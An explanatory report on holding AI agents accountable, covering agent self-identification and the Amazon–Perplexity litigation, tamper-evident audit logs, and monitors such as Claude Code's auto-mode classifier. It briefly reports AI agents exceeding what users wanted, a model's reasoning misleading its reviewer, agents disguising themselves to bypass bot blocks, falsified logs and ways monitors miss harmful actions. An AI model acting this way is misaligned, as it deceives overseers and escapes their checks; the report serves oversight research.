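Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. At least 17 of the 30 agents were in neither the group with published identifiers nor the group that resembled ordinary browsers.

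The figure of 21 counts missing documents, so fewer agents may actually have failed to disclose. The number could also be higher, because a company may not follow its published policy. For example, Perplexity published user-agent strings for its bots, but Staufer and colleagues cite a Cloudflare finding that undeclared crawlers had used generic strings to get around blocks. The business platforms make the overall picture look somewhat worse than it is for websites, since some of these agents work mostly inside a company's own databases and seldom visit outside sites.

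The developers of the six browser-like agents also differ in how much blame they deserve. An agent that operates the user's own browser will look like Chrome on a home connection even if nobody tries to disguise it. Browser Use, by contrast, advertises that its agent can bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

Since then, the standards have advanced more than the products. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) set out a joint Cloudflare and Google version of the signing method in June, and the IETF's working group replaced it with its own draft in August. *web-bot-auth*, a blog's guide to the protocol, says the group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026, but they were still drafts in September. OpenAI now also signs requests from the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work. But when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse,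 in September, Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon had already spent most of a year in court over the same complaint against another company. Its problem was the reverse of the Oslo hotel's. The agent used the customer's account, so Amazon could see which customer the shopping was for, but not whether the customer or an agent was clicking.

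The agent is an optional assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, explains how it works. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed the assistant and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the assistant.

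Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). The claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. An appeals court suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

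On 4 August, three judges of that court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the order. The federal law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Smith reasoned that this means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the browser, so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help.

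Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers directed the assistant, so the steps the assistant took autonomously should count as Perplexity's actions. This argument has some merit, because a user who asks for a kettle does not choose each click. But the law is mainly criminal, and courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in favour of the accused. Smith also warns that Amazon's interpretation could make users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

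The ruling is narrow, and the judges did not decide that an agent has a right to hide what it is. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, notes that the ruling concerns agents that run on a shopper's own machine. An agent in its provider's data centre contacts the shop's servers directly, so the main fact behind the decision would not apply to it. Smith expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs). Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

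On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter if it changes the technical facts, because the judges based their decision only on the record before them.

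Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The message follows the logic of the August ruling. If it is the user who enters the store, Amazon would naturally enforce its contract with the user. But this also makes customers responsible for an agent when they may not know whether it identifies itself and cannot easily change that if it doesn't.

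Amazon blocked Muse even though, according to Amazon, Muse did not identify itself. A large retailer can develop ways to recognise agents from other evidence, and Amazon's employees had already spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. A small hotel cannot do the same, so it depends much more on agents identifying themselves honestly.

### Objections to identifiers

Signatures prevent impersonation, so they would have stopped the impostors that Kim and colleagues found. But a sender can still conceal its identity by leaving off the signature, as easily as it could leave off the labels that Chan proposed.

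A website can require credentials only for actions risky enough to justify them, and leave ordinary reading open to unsigned visitors. A bank, for example, can require both people and agents to prove their authority before a transfer. An agent that removes its delegation credential then cannot make the transfer. Agents can still pass as people wherever a site is open to everyone, including most pages where they might inflate a view count.

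Identifiers also make it easier for a large site to exclude its rivals' agents. PPC Land reports that Amazon, for example, changed its robots.txt file in August 2025 to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta while developing its own shopping tools. One of these tools, Buy For Me, buys products from other companies' websites. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

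Perplexity argued in court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that easier shopping should bring Amazon more sales and happier customers.

Amazon says a business should be able to decide which intermediaries it deals with. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon also cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

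Amazon could have good reasons to worry about agents in customers' accounts and still benefit from excluding competitors. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had claimed, for example, that Comet's assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges thought customers might not blame Amazon for the failings of an assistant they had chosen.

No signature format can resolve this conflict, because a site that can recognise an agent can also block it, and an agent that signs every request is the easiest to block. This gave Perplexity an incentive not to identify its agent. A duty to identify agents would therefore be fairer, and easier to enforce, if large platforms also had to justify refusing an agent on the basis of its conduct or security. Platforms would lose some freedom to choose their business partners, and regulators would have to judge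 whether a security concern was genuine.

The last objection is about users' privacy, a concern Chan and colleagues raised in 2024. A company's signature reveals little about its customers if thousands of them share a key. But someone who runs an agent at home and signs its requests with a personal domain would leave the same name on every site the agent visits. Giving each customer a separate permanent key would have the same effect.

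Luitel proposes keeping names and account numbers out of the task reference. Even a random reference can link a person's activity across services, so it should expire quickly and be visible only to the companies involved in the task. A hotel could quote the reference in a complaint, but only the travel company could connect it to a customer. A court could order the travel company to reveal the customer's name. This protects users better than sending their identity with every request, but it works only if the travel company keeps a record of which customer each reference belongs to and the hotel knows which company to ask.

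## What must a record contain for someone to answer for an action?

A useful record of an agent's action shows an investigator who acted, on whose authority, under which policy, with what input, what the agent did, what resulted and which earlier action led to the action. The record must also be difficult to alter without detection and difficult to leave incomplete. Cryptography makes alterations easy to detect. Completeness is harder to ensure because a log with a missing entry can look normal.

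### The fields

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as reconstructing what an agent did, checking it against a policy and working out who was responsible. One missing field can make this impossible. Suppose the travel company's policy lets its agent buy a non-refundable ticket only if the user has accepted the fare conditions. If the log has no field for fare conditions, nobody can determine from it whether any purchase complied, even if it lists every purchase. The paper calls the policy undecidable in such a case, which is neither a violation nor evidence of compliance.

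| Question | What the entry should hold | What is hard to settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent, its version and the particular run | Whether the same faulty version made other mistakes |
| On whose authority? | The user, and the permission that covers the action | Whether anyone entitled to approve the action did so |
| Under which policy? | The rules, their version and the decision they led to | Whether the action broke the rules in force that day |
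| With what input? | The exact details, such as recipient, amount and fare | Whether the permission covered this particular action |
| What did the agent do? | The operation and its time, including failed attempts | Whether the agent got its way by retrying after a refusal |
| What resulted? | The response, error or changed data | Whether harm occurred and how to undo it |
| What led to it? | References to earlier entries | Whether the mistake began with the user, the agent or a supplier |

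The field that records who authorised an action is easy to get wrong. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented firm whose agent may email a document to an outsider only if a person has approved the recipient and the file. The agent's log shows that somebody confirmed one such email in the agent's chat window. But the log of the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, shows no permission for that email. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete. The confirmation in the chat window proves only that the agent's own software registered a click under somebody's account, and even a proper permission would not show what the approver understood.

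Proposed standards do not always require the details of an action. Zhao and colleagues note that an IETF draft on agent identity sets seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect. A log could meet that minimum by recording that an agent sent an email, but not to whom.

A record should include failed attempts because they can change how an auditor interprets a later success. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. The agent then rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of only successes would show one approved email, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found wording that got past the check.

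### Two linked entries

Here is how the travel company might log the purchase of the tickets to Oslo. The format is made up, but it combines fields from several current proposals.

```
{"record": "r-21", "trace": "trip-8841", "caused_by": ["r-03", "r-14"],
 "time": "2027-02-01T10:02:14Z", "written_by": "travelco-gateway",
 "agent": "trip-agent 2.1, run 77", "on_behalf_of": "user-5520",
 "permission": "p-310", "policy": "booking-rules v7", "decision": "allow",
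 "action": "buy_flights",
 "input": {"route": "LIS-OSL-LIS", "out": "2027-03-05",
           "back": "2027-03-07", "passengers": 2,
           "fare": "non-refundable", "eur": 612},
 "result": {"status": "success", "booking": "QX7P2M"}}
```

Entry r-03 is the user's request and r-14 is the result of the flight search. Once it has the flights, the agent writes to the tour company's agent:

```
{"record": "r-22", "trace": "trip-8841", "caused_by": ["r-03", "r-21"],
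 "time": "2027-02-01T10:03:05Z", "written_by": "travelco-gateway",
 "agent": "trip-agent 2.1, run 77", "on_behalf_of": "user-5520",
 "permission": "p-311", "policy": "booking-rules v7", "decision": "allow",
 "action": "send_message", "to": "harbourtours.example",
 "input": {"messageId": "msg-3",
           "text": "Harbour tour, 6 March, two adults?"},
 "result": {"status": "delivered"}}
```

The shared identifier, "trip-8841", serves the same purpose as Luitel's task reference. When the tour company's agent reserves a guide, the company can log the same identifier and name r-22 as the cause. An investigator with both logs could trace the reservation from the user's sentence to the guide's calendar.

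In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose this kind of distributed record to the IETF, with each party recording its own conduct. In their example, a user's request for a cheap flight passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Linked records would show which of the three agents dropped the requirement that the flight be cheap. The proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing, and it works only if every company in the chain takes part.

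Linking entries by cause is harder than putting them in order. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another individual IETF draft, requires each entry to name its parent, but defines the parent as the entry immediately before it in the session. If an agent alternates between looking for flights and comparing hotels, an entry may have nothing to do with the one before it. The harness can often fill in a separate "caused_by" field, because it can record which result it gave the model before a call. But if the model had just read forty hotel pages, the harness can only list all forty as possible causes.

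### How a hash chain exposes a change

A log is tamper-evident if later changes to it can be detected. This is usually done with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another text with a given hash. Each entry's hash is used to calculate the next entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that calculates each hash from the previous hash and the entry's number and contents.

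The table shows a chain of three entries, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User approves a trip for up to 1,500 euros | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent buys two non-refundable tickets for 612 euros | 7c1e | e94b |
| 3 | Agent asks about a harbour tour | e94b | 52d0 |

Suppose Ana complains about the fare, and an employee changes "non-refundable" to "refundable" in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets a3f8, but the log still shows e94b. The employee could replace e94b with a3f8, but entry 3 would still list e94b as the previous hash. Correcting that would change entry 3, so its hash would become 1b67 instead of 52d0.

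The forged log is now internally consistent, so only someone who had kept the original final hash, 52d0, could notice the change. A chain therefore makes one altered entry obvious as long as the forger cannot rewrite every entry after it. A company that controls its own log can rewrite them in moments, whether the log has three entries or three million. Changing the last entry is easier still, because there are no later entries to rewrite.

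Cutting entries off the end is just as easy. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system that screens genetic designs produced by AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two still pass every check. The remedy is to deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with an outsider, such as a timestamping service or a public log, at regular intervals. This reveals nothing about the contents. The company can still rewrite whatever it has added since the last deposit, so the interval should be short for payments and other consequential actions.

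Digital signatures have a similar limit. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the strongest of four levels of protection, above hash chains, logs that only allow additions, and no protection. But a company that holds the signing key can rewrite a log and sign the new version, and signing an old log does not prove that nobody changed it before it was signed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that outsiders must still trust an operator that runs its own log.

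### Why a valid log can be incomplete

Zhao and colleagues prove that no check of an agent's own log can establish that the agent always followed a policy. The proof compares two histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval, and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and does not log it. The two logs are identical, so any check that reads only the log must return the same result for both. A reliable check can never return "the agent complied", because that would be false in the second history. Hashes and signatures do not help, because they protect only the entries in the log, and the third email was never logged.

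The invented firm has this problem too. Its agent's log is signed and passes verification, but it shows three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. Comparing the two records exposes this discrepancy, which checking the signature could not. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave open whether that email broke the policy.

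In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on real software. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made aider's harness falsify entries as it wrote them. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification all 28 times because the entries were already false when they were hashed. They also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

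Logs also lose information when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the whole reply and requests a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, the saved records of 19 of 28 runs were missing calls, for this reason or a similar one. The rejected calls never ran, so they did no damage, but an investigator who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do would have no sign that anything was missing.

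Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records, then asked three AI models whether anyone had tampered with the altered and original versions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human volunteers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

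### A second record

A separate record that the harness could not change worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged every message between harness and model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. Software then compared this record with the harness's log, treating anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as an invention or a change. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

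An outside record of what an agent was told is no substitute for a record of what happened. In one experiment, a program changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's log, so the record of messages to the model was also wrong. The record of programs still held the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this revealed the failure in all 11 runs where there was one to hide.

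These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a closed environment, where one observer could watch everything. No single observer can watch the whole trip to Oslo, but the payment service has a list of charges, the airline has a list of tickets and the hotel has a list of bookings. Each list can serve as a second record of one part of the trip. The model provider may also have a record. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the outside record exactly. A customer who buys a "no-logging" service for privacy gives up the provider's record.

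### Recording before the action

An action is harder to leave out of a record if software must write an entry before the action can happen. Sharif added such a rule to the second version of *Agent Audit Trail* because a log written afterwards may be accurate but cannot prove that anyone checked the action first. For AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the draft would require an entry before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message or writing to a database.

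How well the rule works depends on where the recording happens. If the agent's harness holds the payment credentials, a faulty harness can pay without making an entry. The travel company could instead keep the credentials in a gateway, a separate program through which every payment must pass. The gateway checks each request against the policy, writes an entry, and only then contacts the payment service. It records the result in a second entry. If the system crashes between the two entries, the log shows a payment request without a result, so an investigator can tell which payment to check. If the system recorded payments only afterwards, the same crash might leave no trace of the payment.

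When the log is unavailable, the gateway must either refuse payments or let some through unrecorded. If it refuses them, a full disk could stop the company's bookings. The gateway also covers only payments that pass through it, so an agent that can open a browser with a saved card could bypass it. And a gateway in front of a tool cannot record what the tool does next, so it would have missed the email connector that secretly copied messages to an outsider.

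In some settings, it is possible to close every route that bypasses the logging program. Dai and colleagues ran agents in an isolated network whose only exit was that program, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. This isolation is practical for a coding agent, but much less so for an assistant that needs its user's browser, files and accounts.

Marking an entry "before execution" also doesn't prove when the gateway wrote it. Sharif suggests attaching a timestamp from an outside service, which would show that the entry existed by a certain time. If the payment service's clock shows a later charge, the two times together are good evidence that the entry came first. The company that runs the gateway could still switch it off, so the gateway solves only part of the completeness problem. But it makes a missing entry more likely to be the result of a decision by the company than an oversight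 by the agent, and the company is easier to hold to account.

### Evidence on current agents

*Auditable Agents* claims that no agent system can be accountable unless others can audit it. Nian and colleagues support this with evidence on whether developers already meet the requirements for auditability, whether meeting them is practical, and what can still be done when logs are missing.

Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for security problems. The scanner reported 617 problems and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They reason that if a project lacks basic security, its records are unlikely to be trustworthy.

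This is indirect evidence, because the scan looked for security flaws, not missing logs. Some of the findings may also be false alarms. Only 134 of the 617 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the tool on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, it classified 615 of its own 680 findings as probably false. The audit of 16 frameworks by Dai and colleagues supports the same conclusion more directly.

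There is better evidence on how much recording slows an agent. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call and checks it against a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. But its entries identify only the program that made a call, not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

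Nian and colleagues describe a method for use when logs are missing. It hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time, compared with about 4% at best for other methods. Developers must build in the pattern beforehand, and it survives only in text, so the method can't show which agent deleted a customer's record.

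All three tools come from the same research group, and nobody has yet used them together to audit a working system from start to finish. The studies cover only open-source software, and companies' internal systems may have better or worse records.

The claim depends on a narrow definition of accountability, which Nian and colleagues treat as the ability to determine whether a system complied and who was responsible. Under Bovens's definition, a tribunal could order the travel company to refund Ana because the company failed to produce a log, without learning why the agent chose the fare. A good record makes a fair judgement much more likely, but excusing the company whenever a record is missing would give it a reason not to keep one.

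### Agents on a person's own machine

The discussion so far assumes that a company keeps the log, but no company does when someone downloads a model and runs an agent on a home computer. Websites and payment services still record their side of each exchange, but nobody has a record of the agent's instructions, the local files it changed or its reasons for acting. If the local agent uses a model in the cloud, the model's provider may have some of this information.

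Zhang argues in *Right to History* (2026) that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. This extends people's right to see the data others hold about them to include a right to know what software has done on their behalf. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to show how this could work. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks them against the limits the user has set, can hold risky ones for approval, and logs them.

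PunkGo arranges its hashes in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, a user needs to show only the entry and 14 hashes, which total 448 bytes. Ana's friend could therefore prove to a tribunal, without handing over the rest of the log, that an agent had bought certain tickets. On a powerful desktop computer, recording an action took a median of at most 1.3 milliseconds, and the program could handle about 400 actions per second, far more than one person's agents are likely to need.

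PunkGo's record is less complete than the name *Right to History* suggests. When an agent runs a program, PunkGo records the agent's own report of what it did. PunkGo does not run the program itself or check the result, so a faulty agent could act first and then report something else, or nothing. PunkGo also does not log attempts to exceed the user's limits. Zhang chose this to keep rejected actions out of the permanent log, but an investigator would often want to see them.

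The larger limitation is that the user controls the machine. Anyone with full access can stop PunkGo, change the database and rebuild the tree. Users who want to know what their own agents did have no reason to do this, but a hotel that suspects someone used an agent to make fifty false bookings could not rely on that person's record. Zhang suggests publishing the latest hash outside the computer, or running PunkGo in protected hardware that the owner cannot alter. Neither feature exists yet, and a user who intends fraud would not install the program.

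User-held logs therefore protect users well but third parties poorly. When an agent on a home computer harms someone else, the service the agent used, such as a bank or a booking site, will usually have the best evidence.

### Privacy, surveillance and cost

People might object to such logs because they hold personal information. The entries for the Oslo trip contain travel dates, companions and spending, and the full log would also hold Ana's details, although she never used the app. The problem grows as people delegate more, because a log of everything an assistant does for someone could include their private messages and information about their health and debts.

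In a workplace, the field that records whose authority an agent acted on would show what each employee asked for and when. An employer could use it to count employees' tasks, time their breaks or find out who relies most on AI. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because a single company handles all of an agent's traffic.

| Reply | What it protects | What it gives up |
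|---|---|---|
| Record routine actions only in summary | Most everyday details | Evidence of harm that looked routine at the time |
| Store hashes of inputs and outputs | The contents, as long as nobody can guess them | The ability to read what happened, unless somebody kept the original |
| Delete entries after a short time | People whose data would otherwise pile up | Evidence of harm that takes longer to surface |
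| Encrypt the contents and later destroy them | Old contents, while the hash chain still works | The details of old actions, and privacy from the key holder until then |
| Let users hold the log | Users, against the company | Third parties' access, if the user refuses or loses the log |
| Restrict who may read it | People whose data is of no interest to an inquiry | Speed, and independence if the company decides on access |

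Sharif's format keeps raw personal data out of the log by recording hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead, which has two weaknesses. First, if the parties disagree about what a message contained, someone who still has the original can prove that it matches the hash. But if everyone has deleted the original, the hash cannot restore it, and no one can check whether the action complied with a policy that depends on the recipient or the amount. Second, a hash offers little secrecy for short, predictable data. An employee could discover a travel date, for example, by hashing every possible date and looking for a match.

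How long a record is kept should depend on how long the relevant type of harm usually takes to appear. With a six-month limit, the transcript of the January intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6 would have been deleted before Anthropic found it in August. Bias in hiring can take years to become visible. By contrast, the record of a holiday booking might be kept until a few months after the return flight.

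Encryption allows a compromise between keeping a record and deleting it. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of an entry when the retention period ends, but keeps the entry itself, with its hash and the decision. The hash chain doesn't depend on the encrypted text, so an auditor can still verify the chain. The company can show that its system allowed a purchase on 1 February, but can no longer show which flight it was for. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes encrypting entries separately, so that a company can disclose one without exposing the others. Its design goals explicitly exclude completeness, so its log, like any other, has to be checked against a second record.

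Restricting access to records is probably the best protection against surveillance at work, because it leaves the evidence intact for those with a good reason to see it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a reader might receive only statistics or entries without names, or might see particular named entries after showing a third party a compelling need. They also mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. A union or works council could have a say before a manager opens an employee's entries. Restricting access slows investigations, however, and it fails if managers can get the same information from another system.

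A company could combine several of these replies. The travel company might keep full, encrypted details of purchases and messages to outsiders, but only counts of the pages its agent read. It could use Zhao and colleagues' method to decide what to log. Before collecting anything, the company writes down the claim it wants to be able to prove, the period the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records and how to decide whether the claim holds. It can leave out fields that no such claim needs. But nobody can foresee every dispute, so a log designed for the expected questions may not cover a new kind of harm.

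Writing a log takes few resources compared with using it. Besides the few milliseconds per action, Dai and colleagues needed an outside record to check the logs against. This record had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs, and was 2.78 times their size as stored. Chan and colleagues note that more detailed logs need more expertise to analyse. Storing text is cheap compared with hiring skilled investigators, so most entries will go unread.

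An unread log can still be worth keeping because someone can consult it after a complaint, and knowing this may make a company more careful. This does not help with harm that nobody notices, but software can do some checks without a person reading the log. Every night, the travel company's software could compare the payment service's list of charges with the purchases in its own log and report any charge without a matching entry. This would catch a payment that the agent made but that was missing from the log, though it would not reveal a badly chosen fare.

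## Can actions be checked as they happen when there are too many to read?

Software can check every action an agent takes before it takes effect, but people can read only a small fraction of them. Harmful actions are also so rare that even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Companies reduce the problem by having software handle most alarms and asking people about fewer, more important decisions. It is hard to tell how well this works because most published figures come from the companies that run the monitors.

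### Four ways to check an action

The simplest monitor is a fixed rule, such as one that blocks any payment that would take a trip over budget. Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and an auditor can later confirm that the software applied them. But they catch only the problems somebody foresaw, so the budget rule would allow tickets for the wrong weekend if they kept the trip within budget.

Rules can also allow much more than the people who set them realise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users permanently approve a type of command. Someone who approves all Python programs has allowed it to do almost anything, because it can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created standing permissions for shell commands by June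 2026, and many of these permissions were about as broad as approving all Python programs.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual activity. If an agent that usually makes three payments an hour suddenly makes three hundred, software can pause it without assessing each payment. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging heavy use of computing power and agents that start many other agents, because a failure would then do more damage. They also propose combining data from several agents. One agent that moves money quickly may be harmless, but vast numbers doing so at once could bring down a server or a market. Anomaly detection is therefore the most promising method for harm that no single agent causes. However, it can flag harmless activity, such as three hundred payments during a school holiday, and miss harmful behavior that is routine, such as an agent that has always chosen bad fares.

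A second AI model can judge an action in context. In Claude Code, a classifier model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then decides whether the user authorised what the agent is about to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to cancel "my job", a program running on a shared cluster. The agent picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. A fixed rule against deleting jobs would also stop the agent from cancelling the right one, but the classifier can block this deletion because the job may belong to somebody else.

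Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. The Mythos 5 case supports this choice, because the model's reasoning misled the system that reviewed its transcript. Anthropic also withholds the results of tool calls, which may contain instructions that an outsider planted. Without those results, however, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up a job's number or made it up.

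Human approval means the harness pauses and asks a person before it continues. That person may know things the software does not, such as whether Ana would mind a non-refundable ticket, but people are slow and have limited attention.

Claude Code's "auto mode" combines three of these methods. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files without further checks. The agent can also edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review and reverse those changes later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the harness prompts the user to decide what to do.

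### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The company's monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, this gives:

```
Harmful actions caught:          10 × 0.95       = 9.5
False alarms:                    999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
Share of alarms that are real:   9.5 ÷ 1,009.5   ≈ 0.9%
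```

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the monitor judges 99.9% of all actions correctly, because the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful, is so low. There are 99,999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching all ten harmful actions would raise the share of real alarms only to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would raise it to about 9%.

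The assumed rate of ten in a million is plausible. In Anthropic's hacking tests, where intrusions were presumably more likely than in ordinary work, about one run in 23,500 contained an intrusion, and each run consisted of many actions.

If reviewers spent three minutes on each alarm, examining them all would take about 50 hours of work a day. They would also see more than a hundred false alarms for each real one and might come to expect each alarm to be false.

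One remedy is to add a second stage that rechecks the actions the first stage flagged. It can be slower and more careful because it handles only about a thousand actions. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. Another remedy is to check only actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Suppose there are 20,000 of these a day, including eight of the ten harmful actions.

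| What the company checks | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions, one stage | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All actions, two stages | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |
| Irreversible actions, one stage | 7.6 | 20 | 28% |
| Irreversible actions, two stages | 6.8 | 1 | 87% |

Each remedy makes an alarm more likely to be correct but lets more harmful actions through. With both, a person could quickly examine every alarm, but about three harmful actions a day would go unnoticed instead of one every two days. This could be worthwhile if the missed actions are minor and reversible. Reversibility is easy to misjudge, though, because reading a medical record leaves the database unchanged but discloses information that can't be made private again.

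The two-stage figures also depend on the second stage recognising the first stage's mistakes. If both stages use similar models and the same information, the second may well wrongly flag the same innocent actions as the first.

Anthropic has published test results for the two-stage classifier in auto mode. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the calls the first flags. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

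At these rates, a million actions a day would produce about 4,000 false alarms instead of 85,000, and only about one alarm in 480 would be real. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Four thousand false alarms would overwhelm a team of reviewers, but in auto mode nobody has to read most of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and looks for a safer way to do the task. A false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The base-rate problem is therefore most serious where a person has to respond to each alarm, or where a needless refusal does harm, as when a fare expires while the agent looks for another way to pay. Chan and colleagues suggest that users should be able to ask for human review when a monitor obstructs their agent, but users can do this only if they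 find out about the obstruction.

### People who approve almost everything

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users for approval before it ran commands. They approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. This does not prove that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

A controlled study is better evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and had them do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however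 long the session had lasted.

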